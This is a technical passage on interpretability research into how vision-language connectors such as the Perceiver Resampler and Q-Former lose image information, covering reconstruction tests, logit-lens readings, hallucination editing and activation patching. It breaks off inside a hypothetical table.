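A probe tests one property at a time, which someone has to choose and label, whereas reconstruction needs no labels. Researchers train a decoder network to rebuild the patch features from the connector's outputs, and they treat what it cannot rebuild as a sign of loss. *Lost in Embeddings*, by Wenyan Li, Tang and colleagues, is the most direct attempt to measure a resampler's losses this way. It studies Idefics2, whose Perceiver Resampler turns 576 patch features into 64 query outputs, as well as LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL, whose connectors have no learned queries.

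### Which neighbors survive the connector

Their first measure doesn't rebuild anything. It averages an image's vectors into one, both before and after the connector, and finds the $k$ images with the most similar averages in each case. The neighbor overlap is the share of neighbors that appear in both lists:

$$R(x,k) = \frac{|\mathcal{N}_{\text{before}}(x,k) \cap \mathcal{N}_{\text{after}}(x,k)|}{k}.$$

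Suppose the three nearest neighbors of a sparrow photograph are a finch, a wren and a lark before the connector, and a finch, a wren and a crow after it. Two of the three match, so the overlap is 0.67.

On three sets of images from question-answering benchmarks, LLaVA and Idefics2 kept around half of the neighbors, and Qwen2.5-VL kept about a tenth. Even a tenth is well above chance, since two random lists of 100 neighbors from 10,000 images would share about one image on average.

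The researchers also tested retrieval on CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. Recall@5 is the percentage of photographs for which at least one of the five most similar images shows the same species.

| Bird images | LLaVA | Idefics2 | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbor overlap | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| Recall@5 before the connector | 21.82 | 30.81 | 11.74 |
| Recall@5 after the connector | 17.22 | 25.28 | 26.44 |

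Recall@5 was 18% lower after the connector than before it for Idefics2, and 21% lower for LLaVA. The paper's text gives LLaVA's drop as 41.4%, which doesn't match its table. That figure equals the drop in LLaVA's Recall@1, from 9.46 to 5.54, in an appendix that measures similarity by inner product instead of distance.

Qwen2.5-VL kept the fewest neighbors, yet its retrieval score more than doubled. The researchers suspect that further training its vision encoder and merging patches made the outputs more meaningful. The size of the gain also depends on the similarity measure. With inner products, Qwen2.5-VL's Recall@5 rose only from 24.23 before the connector to 26.70 after it. Much of the information about species was therefore already in the patch features, but ordinary distance captured it poorly.

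A low overlap shows that the connector changed which images are nearest to each other, which it can do without losing information. For example, if three images are at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), the second is the nearest to the first. If a connector multiplies the first coordinate by three, the third image becomes the nearest, but dividing by three restores the original positions. For Idefics2, averaging the 64 query outputs also hides any detail that only the separate outputs contain. The overlap also depends on how the images are compared. In an appendix test with LLaVA's vector sizes, overlap at $k = 10$ ranged from 0.38 to 0.55 across three methods, a difference the paper calls minimal.

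Within Idefics2, photographs that kept more of their neighbors were easier to retrieve after the connector, with a rank correlation of 0.28. The correlation with retrieval before the connector, which the connector can't have influenced, was already 0.23, so most of the relationship probably comes from some birds being easier to recognize than others.

### Rebuilding each patch

The second measure works patch by patch. If $x_j$ is the feature of patch $j$, $Z$ the connector's output and $f$ the decoder, the loss for that patch is

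$$\ell_j = \lVert x_j - f(Z)_j \rVert^2 .$$

Training on COCO photographs adjusts the decoder to minimize the total loss over all patches and images. The researchers first standardized the features by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The reported losses must be averages per entry, because a sum over the 1,152 entries of an Idefics2 patch feature would be far larger. On this scale, a decoder that always output the mean, whatever its input, would have a loss of about 1.

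LLaVA's connector keeps one vector per patch, so its decoder is a three-layer network that converts each vector back separately. The connectors in Idefics2 and Qwen2.5-VL output fewer vectors than they receive, and their decoders are 16-layer transformers that process all the vectors together. The researchers made every decoder larger than the connector it had to invert, to avoid creating a new bottleneck.

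| | LLaVA | Idefics2 | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connector parameters | 21 million | 743 million | 45 million |
| Decoder parameters | 27 million | 844 million | 843 million |
| Reconstruction loss, COCO | 0.087 | 0.796 | 1.069 |
| Reconstruction loss, Flickr30k | 0.097 | 0.854 | 1.069 |

Taken at face value, these results mean the decoder recovers about 91% of the variance in LLaVA's patch features, about 20% in Idefics2's and none in Qwen2.5-VL's. Idefics2's resampler would then be losing most of the information in the patch features, and Qwen2.5-VL's connector, which only merges neighboring patches, would be losing all of it.

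### How much of the error comes from the decoder

The best possible prediction of the patch features from $Z$ is their average given $Z$, written $\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z]$. The loss of any decoder splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert X - f(Z)\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert X - \mathbb{E}[X \mid Z]\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert \mathbb{E}[X \mid Z] - f(Z)\rVert^2 .$$

The first part is the error that would remain with a perfect decoder, so it is due to the connector. The second is the extra error that the trained decoder adds. The experiment measures only their sum, so a low loss is much more informative than a high one. For LLaVA on COCO, the connector's part can't exceed 0.087, while for Idefics2 it could be anything from 0 to 0.796. *Lost in Embeddings* acknowledges that its experiments cannot separate the two.

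The Qwen2.5-VL result suggests that the decoder can account for a very large part of the reconstruction loss. The loss was 1.069 on all five datasets for which the paper gives averages, slightly worse than guessing the mean would be on standardized features. Yet the connector improved bird retrieval, which it could not have done if it had erased everything. The decoder probably failed to learn, and perhaps produced nearly the same output for every image. Idefics2's decoder has the same design and was trained the same way, so it may also have fallen well short of the best possible reconstruction.

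In a test on LLaVA, the researchers trained three decoders on the same connector outputs and measured their losses on the VizWiz photographs. The original three-layer network had a loss of 0.050, a five-layer version 0.064, and a transformer with 40 million parameters 0.237. Since the outputs were identical, the decoder accounts for the whole difference. The three-layer figure also conflicts with the paper's main VizWiz result for LLaVA, 0.115, and the researchers don't explain why.

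The transformer result is a fairer comparison with Idefics2, whose loss on VizWiz was 0.907, still nearly four times LLaVA's 0.237. But LLaVA's transformer could match each output to the patch at the same position, while Idefics2's had to learn how 64 outputs, none with a fixed place in the image, contribute to 576 patches. The gap could reflect lost information, a harder decoding problem, or both.

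Another measure in the paper ranks the models in the opposite order. It averages each image's vectors and finds the rotation that best aligns the averages after the connector with those before it. The remaining error was 16.62 for LLaVA, 4.93 for Idefics2 and 4.41 for Qwen2.5-VL. These errors depend on the scale of the vectors, which may differ between models, so they don't establish that LLaVA's connector is the worst. Like losses from different decoders, they aren't suitable for ranking the connectors.

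A useful control would be a resampler of the same size trained specifically for reconstruction. If the same decoder reached a loss of 0.1 on its outputs, neither the 64-vector format nor the decoder's design could explain Idefics2's loss of 0.796. *LoC-Path* (2025), a model for analyzing microscope slides, includes a suitable training method. It hides some of the slide's tiles, and a decoder rebuilds their features from the resampler's outputs, using a separate query for each hidden tile that specifies its position. *Lost in Embeddings* also suggests adding a reconstruction loss to the pretraining of vision-language models.

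### Do poorly rebuilt images get worse answers?

If reconstruction loss reflects missing detail, models should do worse on images with a high loss. For Idefics2 on COCO, captions for the worst-reconstructed quarter of images had a CIDEr score of 40.84, against 66.13 for the best-reconstructed quarter. On Flickr30k, the scores were 29.24 and 53.22. LLaVA showed a smaller gap on COCO (73.98 against 86.96), and Qwen2.5-VL showed almost none.

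The rank correlation between loss and caption score for Idefics2 on COCO was only −0.214, even though the gap between the quarters looks large. Loss therefore accounts for about 5% of the variation in caption rankings.

Image difficulty could produce this correlation even if the resampler lost no information. A crowded street has varied patch features that are hard to predict, and it contains many things a caption could mention, so a model's caption is less likely to agree with the human ones. The paper doesn't test whether Idefics2's reconstruction losses predict LLaVA's caption scores just as well. If they did, image difficulty would be a better explanation than information loss in the resampler.

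Average caption scores also follow the order of the average losses, at 81.28 for LLaVA, 53.64 for Idefics2 and 13.04 for Qwen2.5-VL. This is weak evidence because there are only three models, and they differ in their language models and training data. The researchers note that Qwen2.5-VL is particularly sensitive to the wording of the prompt, which could explain part of its low score.

VizWiz allows a more specific test because its annotations mark the part of each photograph that is relevant to the answer. LLaVA's answers tended to be less accurate when loss was higher in the relevant patches, and more accurate when it was higher in the irrelevant ones. General image difficulty would tend to push both correlations in the same direction, so the contrast supports the view that the location of the loss matters. Small print could still explain part of the result, since it may be hard both to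 reconstruct and to read.

For Idefics2, higher loss correlated with lower accuracy in both the relevant and the irrelevant patches. The researchers conclude that losing information anywhere in the image harms the model's answers. This is possible because each output of a resampler can combine content from many places. But image quality could also explain the correlation, since a blurred or badly lit photograph would be harder both to reconstruct everywhere and to answer questions about. Idefics2, the only model in the study with learned queries, therefore lacks the contrast between relevant and irrelevant patches that made LLaVA's result persuasive. Qwen2.5-VL showed no clear correlation.

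The paper's main example of a lost detail also comes from LLaVA. When asked for the fifth number in a picture, the model answered "18" instead of 8, and patches showing the 8 were among the ten with the highest loss. The lost detail plausibly explains this one error, but LLaVA had by far the lowest average loss of the three models.

### Why rebuilding every feature is too strict a test

Reconstruction loss weights every standardized entry of a patch feature equally, whether or not a task needs it. Suppose a patch feature has 100 independent, standardized entries, and one of them identifies a digit. A connector that keeps only this entry has a reconstruction loss of 0.99, yet the language model can still read the digit. Keeping the other 99 entries instead reduces the loss to 0.01 but discards the digit's identity.

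Reconstruction loss also gives every patch the same importance. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* classifies about 40% of the image vectors in the models it examined as sinks or "dead" tokens, with little semantic content. A resampler that discarded patches like these would have a higher reconstruction loss, but its language model's answers might not change.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Hidden*, give a mathematical condition for recovering selected content without recovering everything. They describe images close to a given photograph by two sets of coordinates, $c$ for the content of interest and $u$ for everything else. The model turns such an image into a vector $h(c,u)$. Let $J_c$ and $J_u$ be the matrices of derivatives that describe how $h$ responds to small changes in $c$ and $u$. The matrix

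$$S = (I - J_u J_u^{+})\,J_c$$

is what remains of the response to $c$ after removing everything that a change in $u$ could imitate. Here $J_u^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, a generalization of the inverse to matrices that don't have one. If the smallest singular value $\gamma$ of $S$ is positive, and $h$ satisfies some smoothness conditions, then a decoder exists that recovers $c$ exactly for images close enough to the original. A small change of size $e$ in $h$, among the vectors that such images produce, then changes the recovered $c$ by at most roughly $e/\gamma$.

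For example, let $h = (c + u_1,\; u_1)$, and let $u_2$ be a third quantity that doesn't affect $h$. Subtracting the second entry from the first gives $c$ exactly, but $u_2$ is lost. If $h$ contained only $c + u_1$, no decoder could separate $c$ from $u_1$. Reconstruction loss would penalize the missing $u_2$ even if $u_2$ described only the texture of the grass.

Jin and colleagues measured positive values of $\gamma$ for the content they tested at different depths in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL. Neither model has a resampler, and the measurements cover only selected directions around particular images. The same test on a resampler's outputs could show whether a chosen detail, such as the color of a button, still changes the outputs in a way that no other change in the image could reproduce.

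Good reconstruction also does not guarantee useful features. *LongCat-Next* (2026) describes training small decoders to rebuild pixels from the outputs of frozen vision encoders. The reconstructions were measured by PSNR, a logarithmic score that rises as pixel error falls. An encoder with random weights scored 30.52, while a pretrained encoder of the same type scored 21.86, which means roughly seven times as much squared error. The random encoder had learned nothing about objects or text, but pixels were easier to recover from its outputs. The paper attributes this partly to residual connections, which add each layer's input to its result and so let pixel information pass through the network.

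*Cosine Misleads* (2026) raises a related objection to training a model's internal vectors to resemble visual features. It argues that neither squared error nor cosine similarity bounds the information these vectors keep about the answer or carry about the input. Vectors can also retain much of an image's meaning when reconstruction is poor. *Semantic Leakage from Image Embeddings* (2026) infers the content of images from their vectors even after lossy transformations, because images with similar meanings remain close together. Partial neighbor overlap could therefore preserve the gist of an image that a decoder cannot rebuild.

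### From query outputs to pixels

Reconstructing the image instead of the patch features makes errors easier to see, but those errors reflect information lost in the vision encoder as well as in the connector. Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) found in *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* that encoders trained on image-based tasks retain much more image information than encoders trained only to match images with text. A pixel-level test of a resampler therefore needs a baseline that reconstructs the image directly from the patch features.

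*Lost in Embeddings* includes such a comparison for LLaVA. The researchers trained a small transformer to convert LLaVA's vectors into input for the image decoder of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The pixel error was 0.2128 for vectors taken before the connector and 0.2443 for those taken after it, and contours were preserved about equally well. They consider the result inconclusive, possibly because of limitations in the image decoder and the amount of training data.

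Pixel reconstruction, like feature reconstruction, depends on the decoder. Jin and colleagues' method roughly halved the image error of the strongest earlier methods they tested, without changing the models that produced the vectors. Anyone using the earlier methods to estimate lost information would have counted recoverable detail as lost.

A decoder can also add content that the image vectors don't contain. *Detached Skip-Links and R-Probe* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) builds a pixel decoder from the first quarter of a language model's layers to test what such a model could recover from the output of a connector that merges patches. The decoder also receives text and the surrounding parts of the image. When the visual signal was withheld, a text description alone reduced the reconstruction error from 1.980 to 1.103. The researchers take this as evidence that the test measures how well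 images and language are aligned. It also means that some of the content in a convincing reconstruction may come from the text.

Luo, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Image Prompt Reconstruction Attacks on Distributed MLLM Inference Frameworks*, used two methods to rebuild images from the image vectors in Gemma 3, Phi 4 Multimodal, Qwen2.5-VL and Llama 4 Scout. The first recovers the pixels of each patch and assembles the patches. It gave detailed results in the early layers but works less well when a model merges patches heavily. The second uses the vectors to guide an image generator, and it recovered the general content at every layer. The first method relies on each patch's information being concentrated in a few vectors, which a resampler doesn't guarantee.

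Nobody appears to have published a pixel-level inversion of the original query outputs of BLIP-2, Flamingo or Idefics2. The closest work uses a modified Q-Former. In *Planting a SEED of Vision in Large Language Model* (2023), it turns an image into 32 discrete codes, each chosen from a fixed list. A "Reverse Q-Former" with 77 learned queries then converts the codes into the input that Stable Diffusion normally receives from text. The generated pictures have the same general content as the originals. The later *Making LLaMA SEE and Draw with SEED Tokenizer* (2023) condenses the 32 codes into a single vector before generating the image.

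These pictures show that the codes preserve an image's subject, but an image generator adds plausible detail wherever its input is vague. A picture of the right kind of bus with the wrong route number would still match the original in general content. The 32 codes also come from a Q-Former retrained for this purpose, so they don't show what BLIP-2's own queries keep.

A small number of outputs doesn't by itself rule out a good reconstruction. *An Image is Worth 32 Tokens for Reconstruction and Generation* (2024) presents TiTok, which rebuilds 256 × 256 pixel images from 32 discrete tokens. Each token can carry far less information than one of BLIP-2's 768-number outputs. TiTok is trained to reconstruct images and BLIP-2 isn't, so BLIP-2's training is at least as likely as its number of queries to explain any missing detail.

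Color is one such detail that researchers could test without a perfect reconstruction. Allakhverdov and colleagues found that certain rotations of an encoder's features predictably change the colors in the reconstructed image. Researchers could apply such a rotation to the patch features before they enter a resampler, then decode the query outputs. If the decoded colors changed as expected, color information must have passed through the queries. If they didn't, researchers would need to repeat the test with a stronger decoder before concluding that the resampler had removed the color information.

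## Reading query outputs as words and editing them

A language model has a vector for every word or word piece in its vocabulary, so researchers can try to describe a query output by finding the words whose vectors are most similar to it. The method doesn't require training a probe or decoder, or choosing a property to test in advance. However, a single word may not express everything a vector encodes. If a vector encodes the fact that a remote control's top button is purple, the nearest words might be "remote" or "purple", and neither would show which button is purple.

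The answer also depends heavily on which of the language model's vectors supply the comparison.

### Three kinds of comparison

*LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) describes the available methods in a common form. Each method has a list of descriptions, each with a reference vector $r_j$. It scores every reference vector against the vector under study, $h$, and returns the highest-scoring descriptions.

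The simplest version uses the language model's word embeddings $e_j$ and scores them by cosine similarity:

$$s_j = \frac{h \cdot e_j}{\lVert h \rVert\, \lVert e_j \rVert}.$$

Reading query outputs as words suits the vectors that BLIP-2 feeds to its language model, before any layer has processed them. The method assumes that the connector translates an image into something like words. BLIP-2's second training stage doesn't require this, because the loss is lower for any 32 vectors that help predict the caption, even if they are far from the word embeddings.

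The logit lens instead takes a vector $h^{(\ell)}$ from layer $\ell$ of the language model and applies the model's output matrix $W_U$, which normally turns the final vector into a prediction:

$$p = \operatorname{softmax}\big(W_U\, h^{(\ell)}\big).$$

The logit lens assumes that the intermediate vector already has the format of a prediction, which is more plausible in late layers than in early ones. It also shows a prediction of the next piece of text, which may differ from the content at the current position. In an example from Krojer and colleagues, an image contains written words, and the logit lens returns "potato" at a patch where their own method returns "couch". The assumption about format is also doubtful at query positions, because training scores the model's predictions only for text and so does little to push the vectors at these positions toward the output format.

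Krojer and colleagues' method, LatentLens, compares $h$ with the vectors that the language model produces for words in whole sentences. They ran about three million image captions through each language model and stored word vectors from eight layers. A patch showing a clock tower might match "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks". The method assumes that the captions cover what the image shows and that the model represents similar visual and textual content in similar directions.

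In a test on 15 vision-language models, GPT-5 judged whether any of the five best-matching words described the marked part of the image or something related to it. Averaged over models and layers, it judged 68% of image vectors interpretable with LatentLens, 32% with word embeddings and 24% with the logit lens. Its agreement with human annotators on a sample of 1,020 judgments was 0.68, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The vectors were the same for all three methods, so an unintelligible result from the logit lens is poor evidence that an image vector lacks content.

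The image vectors entering the language model often resembled text vectors from its middle layers, such as layer 8 or 16, more than those from its first layers. This would explain why searching the input embeddings so often fails.

None of the 15 models uses a Q-Former or a Perceiver Resampler. The nine that Krojer and colleagues trained themselves use a three-layer network that converts each patch feature separately. Their evaluation also relies on location, since GPT-5 receives the image with a red box around the patch and its neighbors. A query output has no single patch to draw a box around. A judge could decide whether a word fits anywhere in the image, but "sky" fits most outdoor photographs regardless of which query produced it. A fair test would need to compare the words' score on the image with their score on unrelated images.

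### Word readings in models with learned queries

There appears to be no published nearest-word study of BLIP-2's query outputs. *Learning to Decompose Visual Features with Latent Textual Prompts* (2022) illustrates the difficulty of reading vectors as words, using trained vectors that enter the text encoder of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Some of these vectors had apt nearest words, such as "red" for one that matched a red flower and a red bird, but others were nearest to meaningless words or symbols. These vectors are also the same for every image, so they are more like learned queries than query outputs.

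BLIP-2's first training stage offers a more natural comparison, because its contrastive loss already measures the similarity between query outputs and text vectors. Researchers could encode a list of words with the Q-Former's text transformer and find the closest word to each of the 32 outputs. But the loss uses only the output most similar to the text, so the words closest to the other outputs might mean little. The second training stage also drops this loss, so the comparison may no longer work for the finished model.

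Shukor and Cord (2024) provide more direct evidence from smaller models with learned queries. In *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, they connected frozen language models to image, video and audio encoders through a small transformer with 10 learned queries. They then applied the language model's output matrix to the vectors at each layer. Image, video and audio vectors produced clearly different word distributions from text vectors, with some overlap, and changed much less from layer to layer. They conclude that the connector does not fully translate an image into words.

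The type of connector seems to matter. Shukor and Cord trained two versions of LLaVA-1.5 with a frozen language model, one with LLaVA's usual connector and one with learned queries. Image vectors were more similar to text vectors in the version with the usual connector. They suggest that keeping all the image vectors helps. If so, success rates from models like those in the LatentLens study may be higher than resamplers would achieve.

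Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2024), in *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models*, provide the clearest word readings from compressed image vectors. They studied DePALM, a captioning model whose transformer connector condenses each image into 10 vectors for a frozen language model. They selected 3,693 COCO photographs for which both the model's caption and a human caption contained "dog". In 1,752 of these photographs (47%), the output matrix ranked "dog" as the most likely word for at least one image position at the last layer.

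The model had also written "dog" in the other 53%, where "dog" was not the top word at any position. The 10 vectors were its only source of information about the image, so although it may have guessed correctly in a few cases, in most of them the vectors must have contained evidence of a dog that the model used. The logit lens can therefore miss information that the model uses.

Parekh and colleagues recorded only the first position that matched, and they do not report how often each position matched. If position 4 accounted for most of the matches for dogs, it might have a special role, while an even spread would suggest that any position can represent the main subject.

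Position in the sequence complicates such counts. In a language model that reads from left to right, each position can use information from earlier positions but not later ones. When the image vectors come first, none of them can receive information from the caption, so the word "dog" at an image position cannot be a copy of the model's own text. But the vector at position 10 can contain information from the first nine. Only the reading at the first position depends on a single query output, and later positions might match more often because they have more information to use.

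The logit lens doesn't transfer directly to every resampler model. Flamingo's query outputs never occupy positions in the text sequence. One could instead apply the output matrix to what a gated cross-attention layer adds to a text position, but that addition mixes all 64 query outputs. In BLIP-2 with FlanT5, the query outputs enter the encoder, while the output matrix belongs to the decoder. Idefics2 is a better candidate because its 64 query outputs enter the sequence of a left-to-right model.

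### Internal confidence in InstructBLIP

Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, applied the logit lens to InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5. They wanted to detect hallucinated objects, meaning objects that a caption mentions but the image doesn't contain. For an object $o$, they define the model's internal confidence as

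$$c_o = \max_{\ell,\, i}\; \operatorname{softmax}\big(W_U\, h_i^{(\ell)}\big)_o ,$$

where $i$ runs over the image positions and $\ell$ over the layers. In InstructBLIP, with 32 query positions and a language model of 32 layers, this is the highest of 1,024 probabilities. If the object's name consists of several tokens, the measure uses the most probable one.

InstructBLIP's caption for one photograph described a man at a table with a chocolate cake, a fork and a bowl. The model's internal confidence was 99.8% for "cake", 97.5% for "fork", 94.2% for "table", 25.5% for "man" and 0.4% for "bowl".

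Across 5,000 COCO images, confidence was generally higher for present objects than for absent ones. Jiang and colleagues then used this confidence to separate real from hallucinated objects in the models' captions. The baseline was the probability the model assigned to the object's name when writing it. In the table, mean average precision (mAP) measures how well a score ranks real objects above hallucinated ones. ROC AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen real object scores higher than a randomly chosen hallucinated one, so 0.5 is chance.

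| Model | mAP, baseline | mAP, internal confidence | Relative gain in mAP | ROC AUC, baseline | ROC AUC, internal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 0.53 | 0.78 | 47.17% | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 22.45% | 0.47 | 0.68 |

InstructBLIP, the model with learned queries, gained more. Part of the gain reflects a weak baseline, which was close to chance for both models. On two newer models, LLaVA-NeXT and Cambrian-1, the baseline was stronger and mAP rose by only 0.02 and 0.03.

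Because the query positions come before the prompt and the caption, everything the lens decodes there is computed from the query outputs. The 32 outputs together must therefore contain much of the information about which objects are present. This agrees with the probing results on object categories, and the lens uses the model's own output matrix instead of a trained classifier. The language model could also have added its own associations by the layer where the maximum occurs. For example, a vector that represents a dining table might raise the probability of "chair" even if the picture has no chair.

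Low confidence in an object's name doesn't establish that the object is absent. Jiang and colleagues also tested how often the lens placed the correct object name among its top three words for a patch. It did so for 92.0% of patches showing a toilet but only 0.5% of those showing a person. They suspect that patches showing people produce more specific words, such as "skier" or "doctor", which take probability away from "person".

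Taking a maximum also discards which query and layer produced it. The highest probability for "dog" could come from query 7 in one photograph and query 20 in the next. Jiang and colleagues used the values at individual positions to outline objects, but only in LLaVA, where each position corresponds to a patch. These outlines matched the true ones better than raw attention did, with a mean overlap of 54.3% against 39.3%. In InstructBLIP, the values would first have to be assigned to patches using query-to-patch maps, which would add their own uncertainties.

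### Removing an object's direction

Jiang and colleagues also edited the vectors to test whether they could stop a model from mentioning an object. They run the object's name through the language model and take the vector $t$ of its last token at a chosen layer. They then change the vector $k$ at every image position:

$$k' = \begin{cases} k - \alpha\, \dfrac{k \cdot t}{\lVert t \rVert^2}\, t & \text{if } k \cdot t > 0,\\[2mm] k & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

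The fraction measures how far $k$ extends in the direction of $t$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. Suppose $t = (2, 0)$ and $k = (3, 4)$. Then $k \cdot t = 6$ and $\lVert t \rVert^2 = 4$, so the part of $k$ along $t$ is $1.5 \times (2, 0) = (3, 0)$. With $\alpha = 1$, the result is $(0, 4)$, which has no component in the object's direction. A vector such as $(-1, 4)$ already points away from $t$, so the edit leaves it unchanged.

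With the $\alpha = 1.5$ used for InstructBLIP, $(3, 4)$ becomes $(-1.5, 4)$. With the $\alpha = 3.5$ used for LLaVA, it becomes $(-7.5, 4)$. At these strengths, the edit reverses the vector's component along the object's direction rather than just erasing it. A successful edit might therefore work by discouraging the object's name, not just by removing information about the object.

The edit worked best at layer 1 in InstructBLIP and layer 19 in LLaVA. The researchers applied it to objects mentioned in captions of 5,000 COCO images, one at a time or all together. They used human annotations to tell hallucinated objects from correctly detected ones. All values in the table are percentages.

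| Model | Objects edited out | Removed singly | Removed together | Captions with a hallucinated object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | None | – | – | 54.1 |
| InstructBLIP | Hallucinated | 83.3 | 74.3 | 33.2 |
| InstructBLIP | Correctly detected | 16.2 | 15.0 | 58.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | None | – | – | 51.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Hallucinated | 86.0 | 72.8 | 35.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Correctly detected | 6.9 | 8.3 | 52.4 |

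The edit had side effects. Hallucinated objects in InstructBLIP's captions fell 41%, from 4,545 to 2,672. If the edit removed 74.3% of the original ones, about 1,170 of them remained, so roughly 1,500 of the 2,672 must have been new. The number of correctly detected objects barely changed, from 14,178 to 14,189, but the edit could have replaced some real objects in the captions with other real ones. In one of the paper's examples, the caption changed from a young woman on a bench to a young man on a railing.

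The benefit was smaller without human annotations. Jiang and colleagues treated any object with an internal confidence below 20% as hallucinated and edited it out of InstructBLIP's vectors. On 500 images, the number of hallucinated objects fell from 564 to 419 (25.7%).

They say hallucinated objects are easier to remove than real ones because they appear more weakly in the image vectors. Real objects may also be harder to remove because they leave several kinds of evidence. If the query outputs represent a dog's fur, leash and shape in directions other than that of the word "dog", the language model could still infer that there is a dog. InstructBLIP still mentioned about 84% of correctly detected objects after an edit targeting each one individually, so a single word direction captures only part of what the query outputs contain about most objects.

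InstructBLIP's vectors were edited at layer 1, where the query positions have had little opportunity to exchange information inside the language model, so the edited vectors should still be fairly close to the query outputs. But most other combinations of layers caused InstructBLIP to lose correctly detected objects, while LLaVA tolerated a wide range. Jiang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning LLaVA's language model aligned its image vectors more closely with text, whereas InstructBLIP's language model stayed frozen.

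When the edit changes all 32 query positions at once, it shows that directions taken from object names affect the caption, but not which query carries a given object. Editing one position at a time could help identify that query. If changing only position 7 removed "bench" as often as changing all 32, that position would be the main carrier. If no single change had any effect, the object's direction would probably be present at several positions. Activation patching, which swaps in a vector from another image, can address the same question without choosing a word. Either experiment should also include edits of the same size in unrelated directions, to measure how much any disturbance of that size changes the caption.

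The results are also specific to descriptions. Because InstructBLIP's query outputs depend on the instruction, a question about a bus's route number could produce outputs that represent the other objects much more weakly. On finer details, the paper gives selected examples in which editing corrected InstructBLIP's answers about color or number, but reports no success rate.

### Directions without names

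Vocabulary readings can only find content that resembles a word or a stored phrase. Sparse autoencoders look for recurring directions first and leave the naming for later. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rebuilds a vector $x$ from a small number of learned features. In the version that Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, use, it computes

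$$z = \operatorname{TopK}\big(\operatorname{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\top}(x - b))\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\top} z + b .$$

TopK keeps the $K$ largest entries of $z$ and sets the rest to zero. Each remaining entry adds a multiple of one learned direction to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.

Their autoencoder takes its input from layer 24 of LLaVA-NeXT's language model and has 131,072 features, at most 256 of which are active for any vector. To name a feature, they give another model the five images that activate it most, with the inactive patches blacked out. Among the first 5,000 features, they found 470 that represented visual concepts, 2,291 that represented textual concepts and 132 that combined both.

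Other studies apply the technique elsewhere in the model. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) examines the vision encoder, before any connector. *Line of Sight* (2025) trains autoencoders on five middle layers of a language model, and *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses layer 21 of Qwen3-VL, where the image forms a 24 × 24 grid. None of these studies trains an autoencoder on the outputs of a Q-Former or Perceiver Resampler.

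Such an experiment could help resolve the disagreement over whether individual queries have recognizable subjects. Researchers could train one autoencoder on all 32 of BLIP-2's query outputs from many images, then count how often each feature is active at each query. A wheel feature that was active almost only at query 7, rather than equally often at every query, would be evidence of specialization. Xu and colleagues saw single queries attending to several unrelated regions, and the autoencoder could show whether such a query carries several separable features or an undivided summary. Naming the features would be harder than in LLaVA-NeXT, because a query output doesn't correspond to particular patches that could be left visible while the rest of the image is blacked out.

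## Activation patching in BLIP-2 and Flamingo-family models

Activation patching copies a vector from one run of a model into another and measures how the answer changes. Unlike Jiang and colleagues' edits to InstructBLIP, it doesn't require a word for the property being tested. Patching a single query's output tests whether that query carries information that the language model uses.

### Swapping query outputs between two images

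The procedure starts with two images that differ in one property, such as a photograph of a red bus and a copy in which the bus is blue. Both go through the resampler, which gives two sets of query outputs. The language model then receives a mixed set, with some outputs from the red-bus image and the rest from the blue-bus image, along with the question "What color is the bus?" Let $S$ be the set of queries taken from the red-bus image and $p_S$ the resulting probability of the answer "red". The normalized effect is

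$$E(S) = \frac{p_S - p_{\varnothing}}{p_{\text{all}} - p_{\varnothing}},$$

where $p_{\varnothing}$ and $p_{\text{all}}$ are the probabilities for the unmixed blue-bus and red-bus sets. Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, normalize their results in the same way. A value of 0 means that the swap did nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the answer "red". Restoring query 7 alone has the effect $E(\{7\})$. Removing it alone, by taking every output except number 7 from the red-bus image, costs $1 - E(\text{all except } 7)$.

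The effect can fall outside the range from 0 to 1 because the model may handle a mixture of two images worse than either image alone. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026) reports values below 0 and above 1 for a similarly normalized score when an intervention covers only some of a model's layers.

Swapping all the outputs always gives exactly 1, because BLIP-2's language model has no other access to the image. A complete swap is equivalent to giving it the other photograph, so the result is useful only as a check on the code.

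If the model gives the same answer for both buses, the denominator is close to zero and the formula gives no meaningful result. One can then compare the two sets of query outputs directly. If they are identical, the difference in color was lost in the encoder or the resampler. If they differ, the outputs retain some trace of the color, but it did not change the language model's answer.

The choice of images determines what the experiment measures. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) similarly notes that, for text prompts, the altered prompt "essentially defines the task". Replacing the red bus with an empty street would test for the presence of a bus as well as its color, so a query that represented only the bus could appear to encode red.

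### When removing one query looks harmless

In a hypothetical example, three of BLIP-2's 32 queries each represent the color of the bus, and the other 29 contain nothing about it. The table shows how the answer might depend on how many of the three come from the red-bus image.

| Color queries taken from the red-bus image | Probability of "red" | Normalized effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
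| 1 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

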